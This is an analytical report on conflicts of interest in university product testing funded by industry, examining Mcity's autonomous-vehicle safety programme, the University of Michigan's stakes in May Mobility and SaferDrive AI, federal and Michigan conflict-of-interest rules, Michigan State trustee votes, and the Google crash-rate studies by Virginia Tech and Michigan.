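# Conflicts of interest when public universities test products for the companies that fund them

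## How universities come to test products for the companies that fund them

Many public universities test products for companies that also fund them. At the University of Michigan, a carmaker with yearly revenue above $1 billion can pay $50,000 a year to join Mcity, the university's test track for automated vehicles. The centre that collects these dues also assesses how safely such vehicles drive. Mcity's *For Industry* lists dues of $15,000 for smaller firms and $5,000 for startups, or twice the amount in kind.

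Similar arrangements exist at laboratories that crash-test roadside barriers, institutes that estimate how often self-driving cars crash, and university groups that rank AI models. Each involves a conflict of interest, a situation in which a financial or other stake could sway a professional judgement, whether or not it does. City officials, regulators, juries and buyers act on those judgements, and few of them could repeat the tests.

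### What each side gets

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point to legitimacy as a reason technology companies work with universities. They argue that outsiders discount a company's research on its own products, and that academic partners lend the research credibility while the company keeps some control over the topics. A lack of staff does not explain these partnerships, since technology companies have far larger research budgets than any academic laboratory. Vehicle developers often seek this credibility with city governments. Krisher (2024), in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*, reported the argument of Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, that developers whose vehicles had passed a basic driving test would "face less resistance from the cities".

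Members of a centre like Mcity also get priority on the track at reduced rates, matching money for projects they direct, student interns and publicity. Mcity gives them more than 70 data sets and asks them to help rank the projects it should fund. One member firm, quoted in The University Record, the university's staff newspaper, valued seeing findings early and being able to steer research towards what was "most useful to our customers and our business".

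Universities test companies' products partly to help cover the cost of their own facilities. According to Mcity's *For Academic Researchers*, the centre divides its yearly operating costs among users. Even Michigan's own faculty pay about $2,400 a day for the track, though a university fund covers 90% of the cost for researchers without a sponsor. A facility funded this way presumably needs outside customers, because when one leaves, the remaining users have to pay more.

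Access to the product matters to universities as much as money. Outside researchers cannot study a proprietary driving system or an unreleased AI model in any depth unless the company provides it. Ties with companies also help students find jobs and bring research findings into products. For these reasons, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, severe critics of industry influence, still oppose a complete separation of universities from industry.

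Medicine has the best figures on how common such ties are. In *Responsibility of Applicants for Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2011), the US Department of Health and Human Services cited one survey that found industry relationships among 28% of academic researchers in 1996 and another that found them among 52.8% in 2007.

### The forms the money takes

| Form | What it is | What it lets the payer influence |
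|---|---|---|
| Commissioned study | A company contracts for a defined piece of work (sponsored research) | The scope and method, and sometimes the data, the draft and the decision to publish |
| Membership fee | Companies pay yearly dues to a research centre (a membership consortium) | The centre's agenda, and who uses its facilities at what price |
| Royalty | The university licenses an invention and takes a share of the sales | Little directly, but the university earns more when the product sells |
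| Equity in a spin-off | The university holds shares in a company that grew out of its research | Little directly, but the shares gain value when the company does well |
| Gift | A company gives money with no contracted work in return | Goodwill, and the hope of another gift |
| Donated chair | An outside donor pays for a professorship | The field of the post, and sometimes a say in the appointment |
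| Free computing or model access | A company supplies processing time or the use of its model | Which products researchers can study, on what terms and for how long |

Commissioned studies are the easiest of these arrangements to examine, because anyone who obtains the contract can read what rights the payer has. Royalties and equity create a conflict without anyone giving instructions, because the university gains financially if its own laboratory finds the product good. Free access gives a company influence because the company can withdraw it. X, formerly Twitter, once told some researchers to delete all the data they had gathered from the platform or pay $42,000 a month, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues.

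### Where influence can enter

Anyone who tests a product has to decide what to ask, which method and baseline to use, which data to rely on, what the results mean, and whether to publish them. A company that funds the test can influence any of these decisions. Much of the evidence below comes from social media research, where, as in vehicle and AI testing, the company holds the data.

A funder can shape the research question even when the researchers are honest. Coca-Cola, for example, funded extensive research on the link between sedentary living and obesity. The link is real, but the research drew attention away from sugar. Companies that help a test centre choose its projects have a weaker form of this influence.

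A claim that a robotaxi is safer than a human driver depends on an estimate of how often human drivers crash, which varies with the roads, drivers and types of crash included. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) notes that universities have often partnered with developers to evaluate automated vehicles and that the field has no agreed method. Industry reviews covering roughly 7 million miles reported 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. Other researchers object that crash-free miles prove little until there are very many of them, that software updates make old miles a poor guide to the current vehicle, and that the fleets operate only in limited areas. When researchers can defend several methods, it is hard to tell afterwards whether the funder's preference influenced the choice.

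Researchers also have discretion over statistical thresholds. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared two pieces of research involving Meta, the owner of Facebook. In a study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with a p-value below 0.1 (the p-value is the chance of a result at least that large if there were no real effect). A later collaboration with academics looked for harms around the 2020 US election and found that votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% after people withdrew from the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the many tests raised the p-value to 0.076, and the team treated the effect as not significant, though it would have met the threshold used in the well-being study. The search for harms therefore used the stricter standard, but this does not show intent, because the correction is ordinary good practice and a different team made each choice.

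A company's control of the data can spoil a study even when everyone means well. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for their data. After several papers had appeared, it emerged that the data set lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that this was deliberate, but the researchers had no other source to check Meta's data against. A university that analyses a developer's driving logs can be in the same position.

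A study is harder to interpret correctly when the company knows something about the test conditions that readers do not. During the election research, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced the amount of harmful content on the platform. The published work did not disclose these measures, so reviewers and editors could not take them into account.

The decision to publish may matter most. Selective publication, which means releasing favourable results and withholding the others, makes the public record misleading even if each result is correct. Facebook employees published a paper on a measure that appeared to cut hate speech. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper by the company on a measure that failed, and they suspect that the published measure was just the first to work. They infer this from the absence of such papers, but outsiders have no better evidence.

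Some journals now accept studies for publication before the results exist, which ought to help. But a company that already holds the data can look at the results privately before deciding whether to propose the study. In a commissioned product test, whether the results are published depends on the contract clause that sets who owns them and who may release them.

### Conflicts, bias and safeguards

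Company funding does not by itself make a result wrong. Studies funded by drug and device makers report higher effectiveness on average than other studies, but a difference in averages doesn't show whether a particular study is faulty. The difference may also arise because companies fund studies of the products most likely to work.

A company can also skew a field without interfering with its researchers, by funding only those whose methods already suit it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection. In their example, heart drug manufacturers funded scientists whose methods tended to find anti-arrhythmic drugs safe and effective, and some of those scientists became prominent because of the funding. Universities usually defend themselves by pointing to the testers' honesty, but that addresses only part of the concern, because all of these scientists could have been sincere.

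A professor who consults for the maker of a product she is testing has an individual conflict, and the university can give the test to a colleague. That does not resolve an institutional conflict, because the colleague has the same employer. The inspector general of HHS, quoted in Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG* (2011), defined an institutional conflict as a risk of undue influence on research decisions from the institution's own royalties, equity, stockholdings or gifts, or from the interests of its senior officials. The University of Michigan was in this position when Mcity tested a shuttle from May Mobility, a company in which the university had a financial interest. The university disclosed that interest in *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023).

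Universities handle conflicts of interest with measures that differ widely in strength. Disclosure means telling a board, journal, regulator or the public that a tie exists, but the tie remains. A management plan sets written conditions under which the person with the tie may continue the work, such as having someone else analyse the data. A firewall is a stronger measure, a rule or body that stops the payer, or anyone else with a stake, from choosing the testers, judging the results or deciding whether to publish them.

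Even disclosure often fails. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people whom the company has funded, while Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge its funding. Because one figure counts people and the other counts papers, the gap only suggests that some funding goes undisclosed. They also found papers whose authors named their industry funder but declared no competing interests, which they attribute to the habits of the field rather than to concealment.

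### The federal rule for health research

The most developed US rule on these conflicts applies to research funded by the Public Health Service, the part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that includes the National Institutes of Health. HHS issued the rule in 1995 and tightened it in 2011.

Under the current HHS rule, investigators must tell the university about any significant financial interest related to their work there. This generally means more than $5,000 from one company over twelve months, down from $10,000 previously, or any equity in a privately held company. The university then decides whether the interest could directly and significantly affect how the investigator plans, carries out or reports the funded work. If it could, the university must put a management plan in place and report the conflict to the funding agency before spending any of the grant, and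 every year after that. HHS cautioned that the $5,000 threshold only triggers disclosure and does not imply that smaller interests are harmless. It described the rule as preventive and conceded that research on how far such interests bias results was limited.

Most product testing falls outside the rule because it involves no health grant, as when a carmaker contracts with a university. But the rule also has an indirect influence, since most universities had modelled their own policies on it, as *Federal Financial Conflict of Interest Rules and Biomedical Research*, a 2014 legal overview from the Congressional Research Service, found. Those policies may have the same gaps. For example, the rule does not require investigators to disclose royalties paid through their own university, which is how inventors are usually paid when the university licenses a device. One commenter asked HHS to stop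 grant recipients from signing agreements that limit an investigator's freedom to speak or publish against a company's interest, but HHS replied that this went beyond the scope of the rule.

Compliance is also uneven. Auditors from the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services found 1,013 funded institutions with no conflict-of-interest policy on their websites. NIH accepted the recommendations but said the auditors had confused different reporting requirements.

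The largest gap in the federal rules concerns the university's own financial interests. The HHS inspector general reported that no federal rule required institutions to identify, report or manage institutional conflicts, and urged NIH to write one, according to JD Supra's *HHS OIG Recommends New Federal Regulations to Govern NIH Grantee Institutions*. HHS left these conflicts out of its 2011 rule revision but promised to consider them later, according to Mondaq's *HHS Issues Long Awaited Final Rule*. The inspector general's office closed its recommendation as unimplemented on 3 April 2024, according to the entry for HHS OIG's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest at NIH Grantees*.

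### Why vehicle makers can choose their tester

In many countries a government body approves a vehicle model before it goes on sale. The United States relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its own product meets the federal standards. Those standards cover a relatively small part of a vehicle, as James Owens, then deputy administrator of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explained around 2021 in *NHTSA and the Future of Automotive Technology*. Everything else falls under a general duty not to present an unreasonable risk, which the agency enforces through investigations and recalls. Even the agency's official test procedures bind only its own compliance testing, as NHTSA (2020) confirmed in a notice, so a manufacturer may use other methods to satisfy itself that its vehicles comply.

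When Owens wrote, there was no performance standard for automated driving. He defended this by arguing that a standard for immature technology could regulate the wrong things. By July 2026, NHTSA had finalised one rule on automated vehicles, which covers occupant protection in a crash and not how well the system drives, and was developing ten more. The agency also invites companies to submit voluntary safety self-assessments. The Congressional Research Service counted 35 companies that had done so since 2017, and 26 of the assessments were public.

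University testing fits into this gap. Liu has called the American system reactive, unlike those in Europe and China, where third parties put automated vehicles through basic tests. He wants a national driver's test that would check, for example, whether a vehicle can turn left without a green arrow and yield to a small pedestrian. Mcity had already built a test of that kind, so he has both expertise and an interest in the proposal.

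Until such a law exists, a university cannot make a company submit a vehicle for testing or wait for the result before putting it on the road. The company can decline the test, have the vehicle tested at another track or, if the contract allows, withhold a poor score.

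## The University of Michigan, its Mcity test track and May Mobility

Mcity opened in July 2015 as a 32-acre imitation of a town, with intersections, traffic signals, building fronts, faded lane markings and graffiti on the road signs. The university and the Michigan Department of Transportation spent about $10 million building it. Companies then paid for much of the research. According to the University of Michigan's *U-M opens Mcity Test Environment for Connected and Driverless Vehicles* (2015), 15 companies had each promised $1 million over three years, and another 33 had promised $150,000 each. These pledges came to almost $20 million, about twice the cost of the track.

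The companies paying $1 million formed the Leadership Circle. They included Ford, General Motors, Honda, Nissan and Toyota, all likely users of a test track for automated vehicles. Parts suppliers, the insurer State Farm and the telephone company Verizon also joined. In October 2017, 11 companies promised another $11 million. Mcity (2017) said that members of the circle help to guide its research and "anticipate and help shape key standards and regulations". A carmaker in the circle could therefore influence both the research on testing and the rules that might later apply to its own vehicles.

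Membership then fell steeply, according to figures from Liu, Mcity's director.

| Period | Leadership Circle | Affiliates | All member companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | 16 | 52 | 68 |
| 2018–2021 | 11 | 41 | 52 |
| 2021–2024 | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| December 2024 | Level abolished | Level abolished | 15 |

In July 2024 Mcity replaced its two membership levels with three, with dues based on company revenue. The top rate of $50,000 is less than a sixth of the yearly price in 2015. Members now influence research partly as partners in Mcity's applications for government grants, and Mcity matches what they spend on their own projects only when the projects fit its interests.

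Mcity now gets far more money from federal grants than from membership dues. Liu put federal funding at more than $50 million over three years, compared with over $25 million of research funded by membership fees over ten years. If all 15 members paid the top rate in cash, their dues would total $750,000 a year, under 5% of the average annual federal funding. This estimate leaves out track rental and any research that companies commission separately. Even so, Mcity could probably now lose any one member's dues without much harm, whereas in 2015 each Leadership Circle company contributed a third of a million dollars a year.

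Mcity still has an interest in how its tests turn out when grants fund its work. Some of the federal money pays for public demonstrations of automated vehicles, and a partner in a demonstration usually wants it to go ahead. In March 2025, Mcity became part of the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, which has studied human crash rates for the robotaxi company Cruise. Liu now directs both.

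### The Mcity Safety Assessment Program

Mcity's test for automated vehicles has two parts. The Driver's License Test checks basic competence in known situations, and the Driving Intelligence Test estimates how often a vehicle would crash in ordinary traffic. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) described both in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* and applied them to Autoware.Universe, a free, open-source driving system.

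The testers can evaluate the vehicle without knowing how its software works. In the license test on the track, they attach only a satellite-positioning receiver to the vehicle. Because Mcity collects its own data, it is more independent than a university that relies on a developer's driving logs.

For the Driver's License Test, the team chose 14 situations on city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and fair weather. The situations include a car cutting in front of the vehicle and a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Together they cover 71.5% of crashes in comparable local driving. Liu and colleagues present them as a demonstration and do not claim that they cover city driving completely.

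The team then varied each situation to make it easier or harder. For the cut-in, they varied the gap between the two cars and their relative speed, using 11,701 real cut-ins from a public data set to find out which combinations occur on the road. For each combination, they calculated how hard the tested vehicle would have to brake to avoid a collision and compared this with how hard human drivers brake. High-risk cases needed braking as hard as the hardest 1% of human responses, and medium-risk cases fell in the rest of the hardest 10%. The team discarded cases that needed almost no reaction and cases in which no human driver could have avoided a collision.

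The vehicle attempts each case three times, and a collision in any run fails the case. One failed case fails the situation and therefore the whole test. These rules leave testers little room to be lenient once the results are in, but they have discretion earlier, when they choose the situations and cases.

Autoware passed six of the 14 situations. (The paper's introduction gives eight, which is the number Autoware failed.) Overall, it failed 224 of 723 cases. It failed all 51 cases in which an oncoming car drifted into its lane. It passed all 50 cases with a pedestrian at a crosswalk but failed 26 of 33 with a pedestrian crossing elsewhere. In one of those failures the pedestrian started 14.7 metres away, which the team rated as low-risk, but the software braked late and weakly.

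A vehicle that copes with rehearsed situations may still have trouble in others, so the Driving Intelligence Test has it drive whole laps of a simulated Mcity among simulated human drivers who sometimes overlook a car, a light or a sign. The team used five years of Michigan crash data to set how often these lapses happen. The simulated drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in the state's records. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the simulation is realistic, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because they had tuned the drivers to the same records.

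At that crash rate, a direct test could take hundreds of millions of miles. The team shortens the test by making dangerous manoeuvres more common. At each moment, the program identifies the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash and multiplies its chance of a dangerous manoeuvre by 3,000, up to a maximum of 10% for collisions at intersections and 1% elsewhere.

The program corrects for the exaggeration when it adds up the crashes. Suppose that p is the probability, in normal traffic, of everything the other drivers did on a lap, and q is the probability of the same events in the exaggerated traffic. Each lap then gets a weight of p/q, and the estimate over n laps is:

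crash rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of (crash result × p/q)

The crash result is 1 if the vehicle crashed and 0 if it did not. If the program made a sequence of events 1,000 times likelier than normal, a crash in that sequence counts as a thousandth of a crash. This weighting corrects for the raised probability, but not for errors in the simulated traffic.

Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware crashed roughly once every 330 miles, compared with about once every 330,000 miles for the average driver in the Michigan data. The laps also exposed a fault that made the vehicle freeze in a small roundabout after it steered around another car. The team reported this to Autoware's developers, who fixed it.

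The testers gave the software the true positions of other road users, so the crash rate does not include crashes caused by failing to detect them. They also excluded laps on which the vehicle got stuck or the simulation malfunctioned, which could make a vehicle that often got stuck look safer than it is. Both choices are defensible and the paper explains them, but a commercial sponsor would have reason to care about such choices.

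The team also tested a Model 3 running Tesla's Full Self-Driving software on the physical track, using robot platforms that carried a dummy car and a dummy child. The Tesla passed all ten cases, but these covered only two of the 14 situations. Liu and colleagues offered the trial as evidence that the method works on a real track. It is too small to support conclusions about Tesla.

The team released its code and data, so others can repeat the Autoware assessment. Mcity has shown that it will publish a failing score, but anyone can download Autoware, and the team did not need a company's permission to test it. We cannot infer from this result whether Mcity would do the same for a commercial vehicle supplied by its maker.

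Mcity's researchers have since revised the programme. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), they renamed the license test the Behavioral Competency Test. *Part II* (2026) covers the assessment results.

### The university's stake in the test itself

In September 2024 the regents, who govern the university, approved a licence giving a start-up, SaferDrive AI, exclusive worldwide rights to patents on four inventions closely related to the safety programme. Judging by their titles, these include the augmented-reality system for track testing and the simulation of normal and dangerous traffic. Liu founded the company and owns part of it, according to the University of Michigan (2024). The other listed part-owner was its chief executive, Haowei Sun, a research fellow and one of the 2025 paper's four lead authors. In return for the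 licence, the university receives shares, a royalty on sales and the right to buy more shares.

The university and two of its researchers stand to gain if SaferDrive AI's way of testing becomes widely used, which creates a conflict of interest over the test method. In *Generative AI Driven City-Scale Digital Twin for Virtual Testing and Benchmarking*, Liu, Sun and Wang pitch the company's simulation to vehicle developers as a way to cut validation from years to days, and to regulators as a way to find unknown risks. A national driving test of the kind Liu has called for could enlarge the market for such a product.

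The financial interest probably did not prompt the argument for outside testing, since Mcity published a concept for a safety test in 2019, five years before the licence. The case for independent checks is also strong whoever makes it. The interest matters more in choosing between rival test methods, because a city or regulator might ask Liu for advice as a neutral expert.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged only public funders in the 2025 paper and declared no competing interests. A reader would have had to find the regents' records to learn that two of the lead authors partly owned a company with exclusive rights to related inventions. Liu and Sun did give SaferDrive AI as their affiliation on the slide for its product. The paper's declaration may reflect only the habits of the field, which is how Bak-Coleman and colleagues explained similar cases, but there is no public evidence either way.

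Liu also partly owns Connected Traffic Intelligence, which works on traffic signals rather than vehicle testing. In June 2025 the regents approved a licence to the company, and the university again took shares (University of Michigan, 2025).

### May Mobility and the Detroit shuttle

May Mobility makes self-driving shuttles. Edwin Olson, a computer science professor at Michigan, launched it in 2017 with two of the university's graduates. The company licensed five driving technologies that Olson's university laboratory had developed, according to the University of Michigan's *U-M startup May Mobility blazes toward autonomous fleet market*. Olson was then on leave from the university to run the company.

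At least one Mcity member also had a financial link to the start-up. Toyota's venture fund co-led May Mobility's seed round, according to University of Michigan Innovation Partnerships' *May Mobility raises $11.5M in seed funding* (2018). Toyota itself had renewed its membership in Mcity's Leadership Circle a few months earlier.

The university has both bought from May Mobility and done paid work for it. In September 2017 the regents let the university buy one of the company's vehicles for up to $81,000 to fulfil a contract with the US Postal Service. In December 2020 they approved an agreement for May Mobility to pay the university up to $116,000 over about 13 months for work on an automatic system for securing wheelchairs in a self-driving shuttle. The money came from a federal design challenge. Kathleen Klinich, a researcher at the transportation institute, led the work, so Olson was not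 in charge of a project that his own company was funding. The University of Michigan (2020) told the regents that its conflict committee had approved a management plan and that the parties had agreed to it.

Detroit then chose May Mobility to run a free shuttle service for older residents and people with disabilities. The city council unanimously approved a $2.4 million contract in July 2023. In November, Mcity began putting a shuttle through its safety programme, using a vehicle supplied by the company and identical to those that would run in Detroit. Testing was due to last until about February 2024, and the service was due to open in June.

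By then, Mcity had several ties to the project:

- The university had a financial interest in the company.
- Olson, one of the university's professors, was a part-owner.
- Mcity was a partner in the city's project. It belonged to the Michigan Mobility Collaborative, the group behind the pilot, alongside the city, Ford and the transportation institute.

The American Center for Mobility (2024), a separate test site in Ypsilanti, ran its own tests of the shuttle starting in March 2024. A second tester was useful because the university did not control it, but the centre belonged to the same collaborative, so neither tester was fully outside the project. Strict third-party verification requires a check by a body with no stake in the product or the laboratory, and Mcity could not have provided that for this vehicle.

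The size and type of the university's interest in May Mobility remain unclear. The University of Michigan disclosed only that it "has a financial interest" in the company, which could mean shares, royalties from the five licensed technologies, or both. Its agreements with other start-ups don't settle the question, because their terms vary. Of the five agreements that the regents approved in June 2025, three gave the university shares, one gave it a royalty and an option on shares, and one brought only an upfront fee. There is also no evidence that May Mobility was a paying member of Mcity. The published Leadership Circle lists from 2015 and 2017 do not include it.

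Whether readers learned of the financial interest depended on where they read the announcement. The university's engineering news site disclosed it in a line near the end, as did University of Michigan pages aimed at a state audience. Mcity's (2023) own version left the line out but kept a sentence about Liu's professorships from the same closing passage. The City of Detroit's version also left it out, so Detroit residents, who were going to ride in the shuttles, were less likely to see the disclosure than readers of university news. None of the versions mentioned that a Michigan professor partly owned the company. The omissions may have been ordinary editing, but a disclosure at the bottom of a press release is easy to lose when other organisations reuse the text.

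The timing also limited what the test could change. The council had approved the contract four months before the vehicle reached the track, and the November announcement already gave the launch date. The contract may have let the city delay or cancel the service after a bad result, but the announcement gave no pass mark for the shuttle. The service opened in June 2024 as planned, with a safety operator behind the wheel at all times, a safeguard that did not depend on the university's judgement.

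None of the announcements include a score for the shuttle. When the pilot ended, the City of Detroit's *As Accessibili-D AV mobility shuttle nears end of successful 1-year trial* (2025) reported more than 4,000 rides, an average wait of ten minutes and a five-star average from over 700 reviews. These figures show that riders liked the service, but not how the vehicle did in the Driver's License Test or the Driving Intelligence Test. The 2025 paper contains no May Mobility results either.

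The absence is notable because public money paid for the project. In 2019, Detroit won a $7.5 million federal grant for the work that led to the shuttle pilot. In the 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledge a federal grant whose number matches the funding notice on the proposal that the City of Detroit (2019) submitted with Mcity as a partner. Other cities' projects may share that number, but they also thank Tony Geara, the deputy chief of Detroit's mobility office, so the Detroit project probably helped fund the research. If so, taxpayers helped pay for the method. The paper gives detailed results for free software but none for the shuttle that Detroit residents rode in.

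May Mobility still benefited from having taken the test. Olson told METRO Magazine, which covers public transport, that the vehicles "went through the MCity Safety Assessment Program" before the launch. This is true, but passengers could easily take it to mean that the vehicles had done well. Under the program's rule, a vehicle failed the license test if it had a single collision in any run of any case, so it could have gone through the whole program and failed.

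### What the state's conflict statute requires

Olson's dealings with the university needed the regents' approval because of a Michigan law on public employees' interests in public contracts. The University of Michigan's *Regental Action Required Under the State of Michigan Conflict of Interest Statute* (2017) sets out the three conditions for such a contract:

1. The employee promptly discloses the financial interest to the body that has the power to approve the contract, and the disclosure goes on the record.
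2. At least two-thirds of that body's full membership approves the contract in open session, without the employee's vote.
3. The body's minutes name the parties, give the terms (including the length, the money and any use of public staff or facilities) and state the nature of the interest.

The law makes it hard to hide a deal between a university and a professor's company. Without the law, there might be no public record of the $81,000 purchase or the SaferDrive AI licence. Outsiders can compare Liu and Sun's ownership with the declaration in their paper only because of the regents' records.

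But the conditions apply only when an employee has a stake in the contract, so they would not cover a test of a company in which only the university holds shares. The minutes must record the price and duration, but they can omit the terms that matter most in product testing, namely who owns the results and whether the company can stop their publication. Even if the minutes were complete, Detroit might not be able to tell from them whether it has a right to see the score.

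The regents have also voted on deals before they could know how the university would manage the conflicts of interest. A management plan was already in place when they considered the 2020 subcontract. But for the SaferDrive AI licence in 2024 and the traffic-signal licence in 2025, university officials told them that the plans "will be developed", although the conflict committee had already reviewed both deals.

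Mcity engaged M-Vision, a company whose president, Sridhar Lakshmanan, is an associate professor at the university, for a $56,244 research project funded through a Leadership Circle membership agreement. According to the University of Michigan's *Regental Action Required Under the State of Michigan Conflict of Interest Statute* (2024), the work was to run from July 2022 to December 2023, but the regents approved the contract in October 2024. The law calls for approval in advance. If M-Vision kept to the schedule, the regents voted too late to change the project and could only put the conflict on the record. The sum was small, and there is no sign that anyone misused it.

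Regents rarely seem to debate these items. In February 2013 they approved 14 of them in one meeting, unanimously and without discussion (The Ann Arbor Chronicle, 2013). One meeting is weak evidence, but a much longer record exists for another university under the same law.

### Ten years of votes at Michigan State

Reporters at The State News, Michigan State University's student newspaper, compiled every vote the university's trustees had taken on such agreements since 2015. They counted more than 300 agreements, worth at least $24 million in total, in *Board rubber-stamps contracts with conflicts*. The trustees had approved every one unanimously, with no discussion.

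More than $10 million of the total came from one deal, in which the university passed part of a federal grant for internet access to Merit Network, a non-profit organisation whose board was chaired at the time by a senior Michigan State administrator. Many of the other items were minor, such as an $8,800 English horn from a local firm owned by a music professor, who gave a 20% discount and was one of only two suppliers in the world.

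Most of the agreements concerned complex research. Often, a professor's company paid the university for laboratory services, in cash or shares. As in product testing, the university earns money from a company while its staff produce results the company can use. Lisa Bero, who studies research ethics at the University of Colorado, told the paper that such companies can then claim an "impartial, academic source". She added that researchers who test products for companies often have to sign confidentiality agreements, which can stop them from publishing related findings.

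Michigan State says in its defence that experts screen these deals before the trustees see them. Tom Voice, an engineering professor who long chaired the faculty committee on conflicts, said that department chairs and deans settle most conflicts informally. If a professor files a formal disclosure, an administrative office usually deals with it. Harder cases go to the faculty committee, whose members come from several colleges and often bring in specialists. The trustees vote only on the agreements that state law requires them to examine. Voice argued that management plans limit the risks, and that the deals bring in revenue and help turn research into products.

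Unanimous votes would be expected if the screening works well, because bad proposals would never reach the board. The trustees come mainly from business and law and are poorly placed to judge a plan for testing a protein. Even Pat O'Keefe, a former trustee who wanted closer oversight, said that the board often lacked the expertise it needed. The State News did not report how many proposals the committee had rejected or changed, which would show how much the screening achieves.

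O'Keefe's main complaint was that the trustees lacked basic facts. The documents stated only that an employee owned more than 1% of a company, which could mean 2% or 99%. When he asked for details in the trustees' audit committee, administrators either did not know or declined to tell him. He never voted against an agreement, because he thought it would isolate him from the other trustees. The University of Michigan's regents receive little more detail, since their papers usually describe a professor only as a "partial owner".

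The board's chair, Kelly Tebay, insisted that the trustees were committed to "vigorous and appropriate oversight". But when reporters asked her about a deal she had voted for an hour earlier, she said she was not familiar with it and suggested that a committee had examined it. The trustees do have such a committee, and papers from Michigan State University (2026) include the committee's recommendation to approve a copyright licence for a company in which three employees had an interest. O'Keefe had put his questions to the same committee but got few answers.

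The deal that Tebay could not recall involved Erik Martinez-Hackert, a biochemistry professor. The university received $32,241 in federal money to produce and test a protein for his company. The management plan left him in charge of the university's part of the research. It barred him from analysing the results of later animal tests but allowed him to receive summaries of them.

The screening did not always separate professors from their companies' work. In 2019 a company owned by Timothy Grotjohn, an engineering professor, passed $80,000 of a US Navy award to the university, and Grotjohn and a colleague did the work as university employees. In 2020 another of his companies paid the university for a semiconductor design, but the terms excluded him from the work and assigned it to someone else in his department. The second arrangement protected the university's independence better, although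 the work still went to a colleague of the company's owner. The trustees approved both arrangements without discussion.

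## Crash-rate studies by Virginia Tech and Michigan for Google and Cruise

To show that its self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, a company has to compare their crash rate with a human one. It can calculate its own cars' rate from its records, but the human rate, called the crash-rate benchmark, is much harder to get because nobody keeps a full record of human drivers' crashes. Google went to university researchers to get this benchmark for a study published in 2016, and the robotaxi company Cruise did the same for one published in 2023.

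Those researchers worked at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) and the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI), which absorbed Mcity in 2025. In this kind of work, the university supplies the benchmark for comparing crash rates but never handles the vehicle, and the choice of benchmark can decide the result.

### Two answers about the same cars

*A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles* (Schoettle and Sivak, 2015) compared self-driving cars from Google, Delphi and Audi with all conventional vehicles in the United States. Schoettle and Sivak both worked at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI). The study was in effect about Google, whose cars had driven 99% of the 1.2 million self-driving miles and had all 11 crashes. Its data came from public documents, mainly the crash forms California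 requires and Google's own published reports. The self-driving cars crashed 9.1 times per million miles, compared with 1.9 times for human drivers.

Ten weeks later, in January 2016, VTTI published a study that Google had commissioned. VTTI (2016) put Google's rate at 3.2 crashes per million miles and the human rate at 4.2. The Virginia Tech team also counted 11 crashes, presumably the same ones, over a similar distance of about 1.3 million miles. But it had better evidence about each crash, because Google supplied written reports, video and data on how the cars had moved.

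Google's spokesman told Reuters that the company had asked Virginia Tech to look into the topic "given the interest" and to develop a sound method of comparison, according to Gadgets 360 (2016). It is unclear from this whether Google made the request before or after it learned of the Michigan result.

Virginia Tech disclosed that Google had paid for its study. The first sentence of the university's press release, *National crash rate for conventional vehicles*, named Google as the commissioning company, and the library record for *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data*, by Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, lists "Google, Inc." as the sponsor. Neither document shows whether Google could have stopped publication. At Michigan, Schoettle and Sivak named a university programme, Sustainable Worldwide Transportation, as their sponsor and referred readers to its website, but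 did not state in their report who paid for the programme. By then Michigan also had ties to Google's competitors, because carmakers were paying members of Mcity, which had opened that July.

The public heard stronger versions of both results than the researchers could support. Wieczner's Fortune article *Study* (2015) led with the claim that self-driving cars crashed five times as often as conventional cars, an unadjusted figure. Virginia Tech's headline was that conventional cars had the higher crash rate, but the university acknowledged further down the release that it had too little data to be confident about the more severe crashes.

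### How the result turned round

Both teams started from the problem that California made companies report every self-driving car crash, however slight, while the national figure of 1.9 covered only crashes reported to the police.

They dealt with it first by estimating how many human crashes the police never hear about. Schoettle and Sivak took federal estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 24% of injury crashes go unreported. If 60% are missing, the police see 40%, so the true number is 1/0.4, or 2.5 times the reported one. For injury crashes the factor is 1/0.76, or 1.32. Applied to the national totals, this gives roughly:

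3.43 (property damage) + 0.71 (injury) + 0.01 (fatal) ≈ 4.1 crashes per million miles

Virginia Tech's preferred estimate used 25% for injury crashes instead of 24%, which is enough to produce 4.2.

Only Virginia Tech went on to adjust for crash severity. Its researchers used a scale from an earlier federal programme, the Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), which recorded 34 million miles of ordinary driving in 3,300 vehicles fitted with instruments. Level 1 covers crashes with an airbag deployment, an injury, a rollover, a tow or a violent change of speed. Level 2 covers less severe crashes that cause at least about $1,500 of damage and that a driver would be expected to report. Level 3 is minor contact. The team graded Google's 11 crashes on this scale and dropped those at Level 3.

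| Step | Michigan: human | Michigan: self-driving | Virginia Tech: human | Virginia Tech: Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported human crashes against every self-driving crash | 1.9 | 9.1 | 1.9 | 8.7 |
| Add an estimate of unreported human crashes | 4.1 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| Drop minor self-driving crashes | Step not taken | Step not taken | 4.2 | 3.2 |

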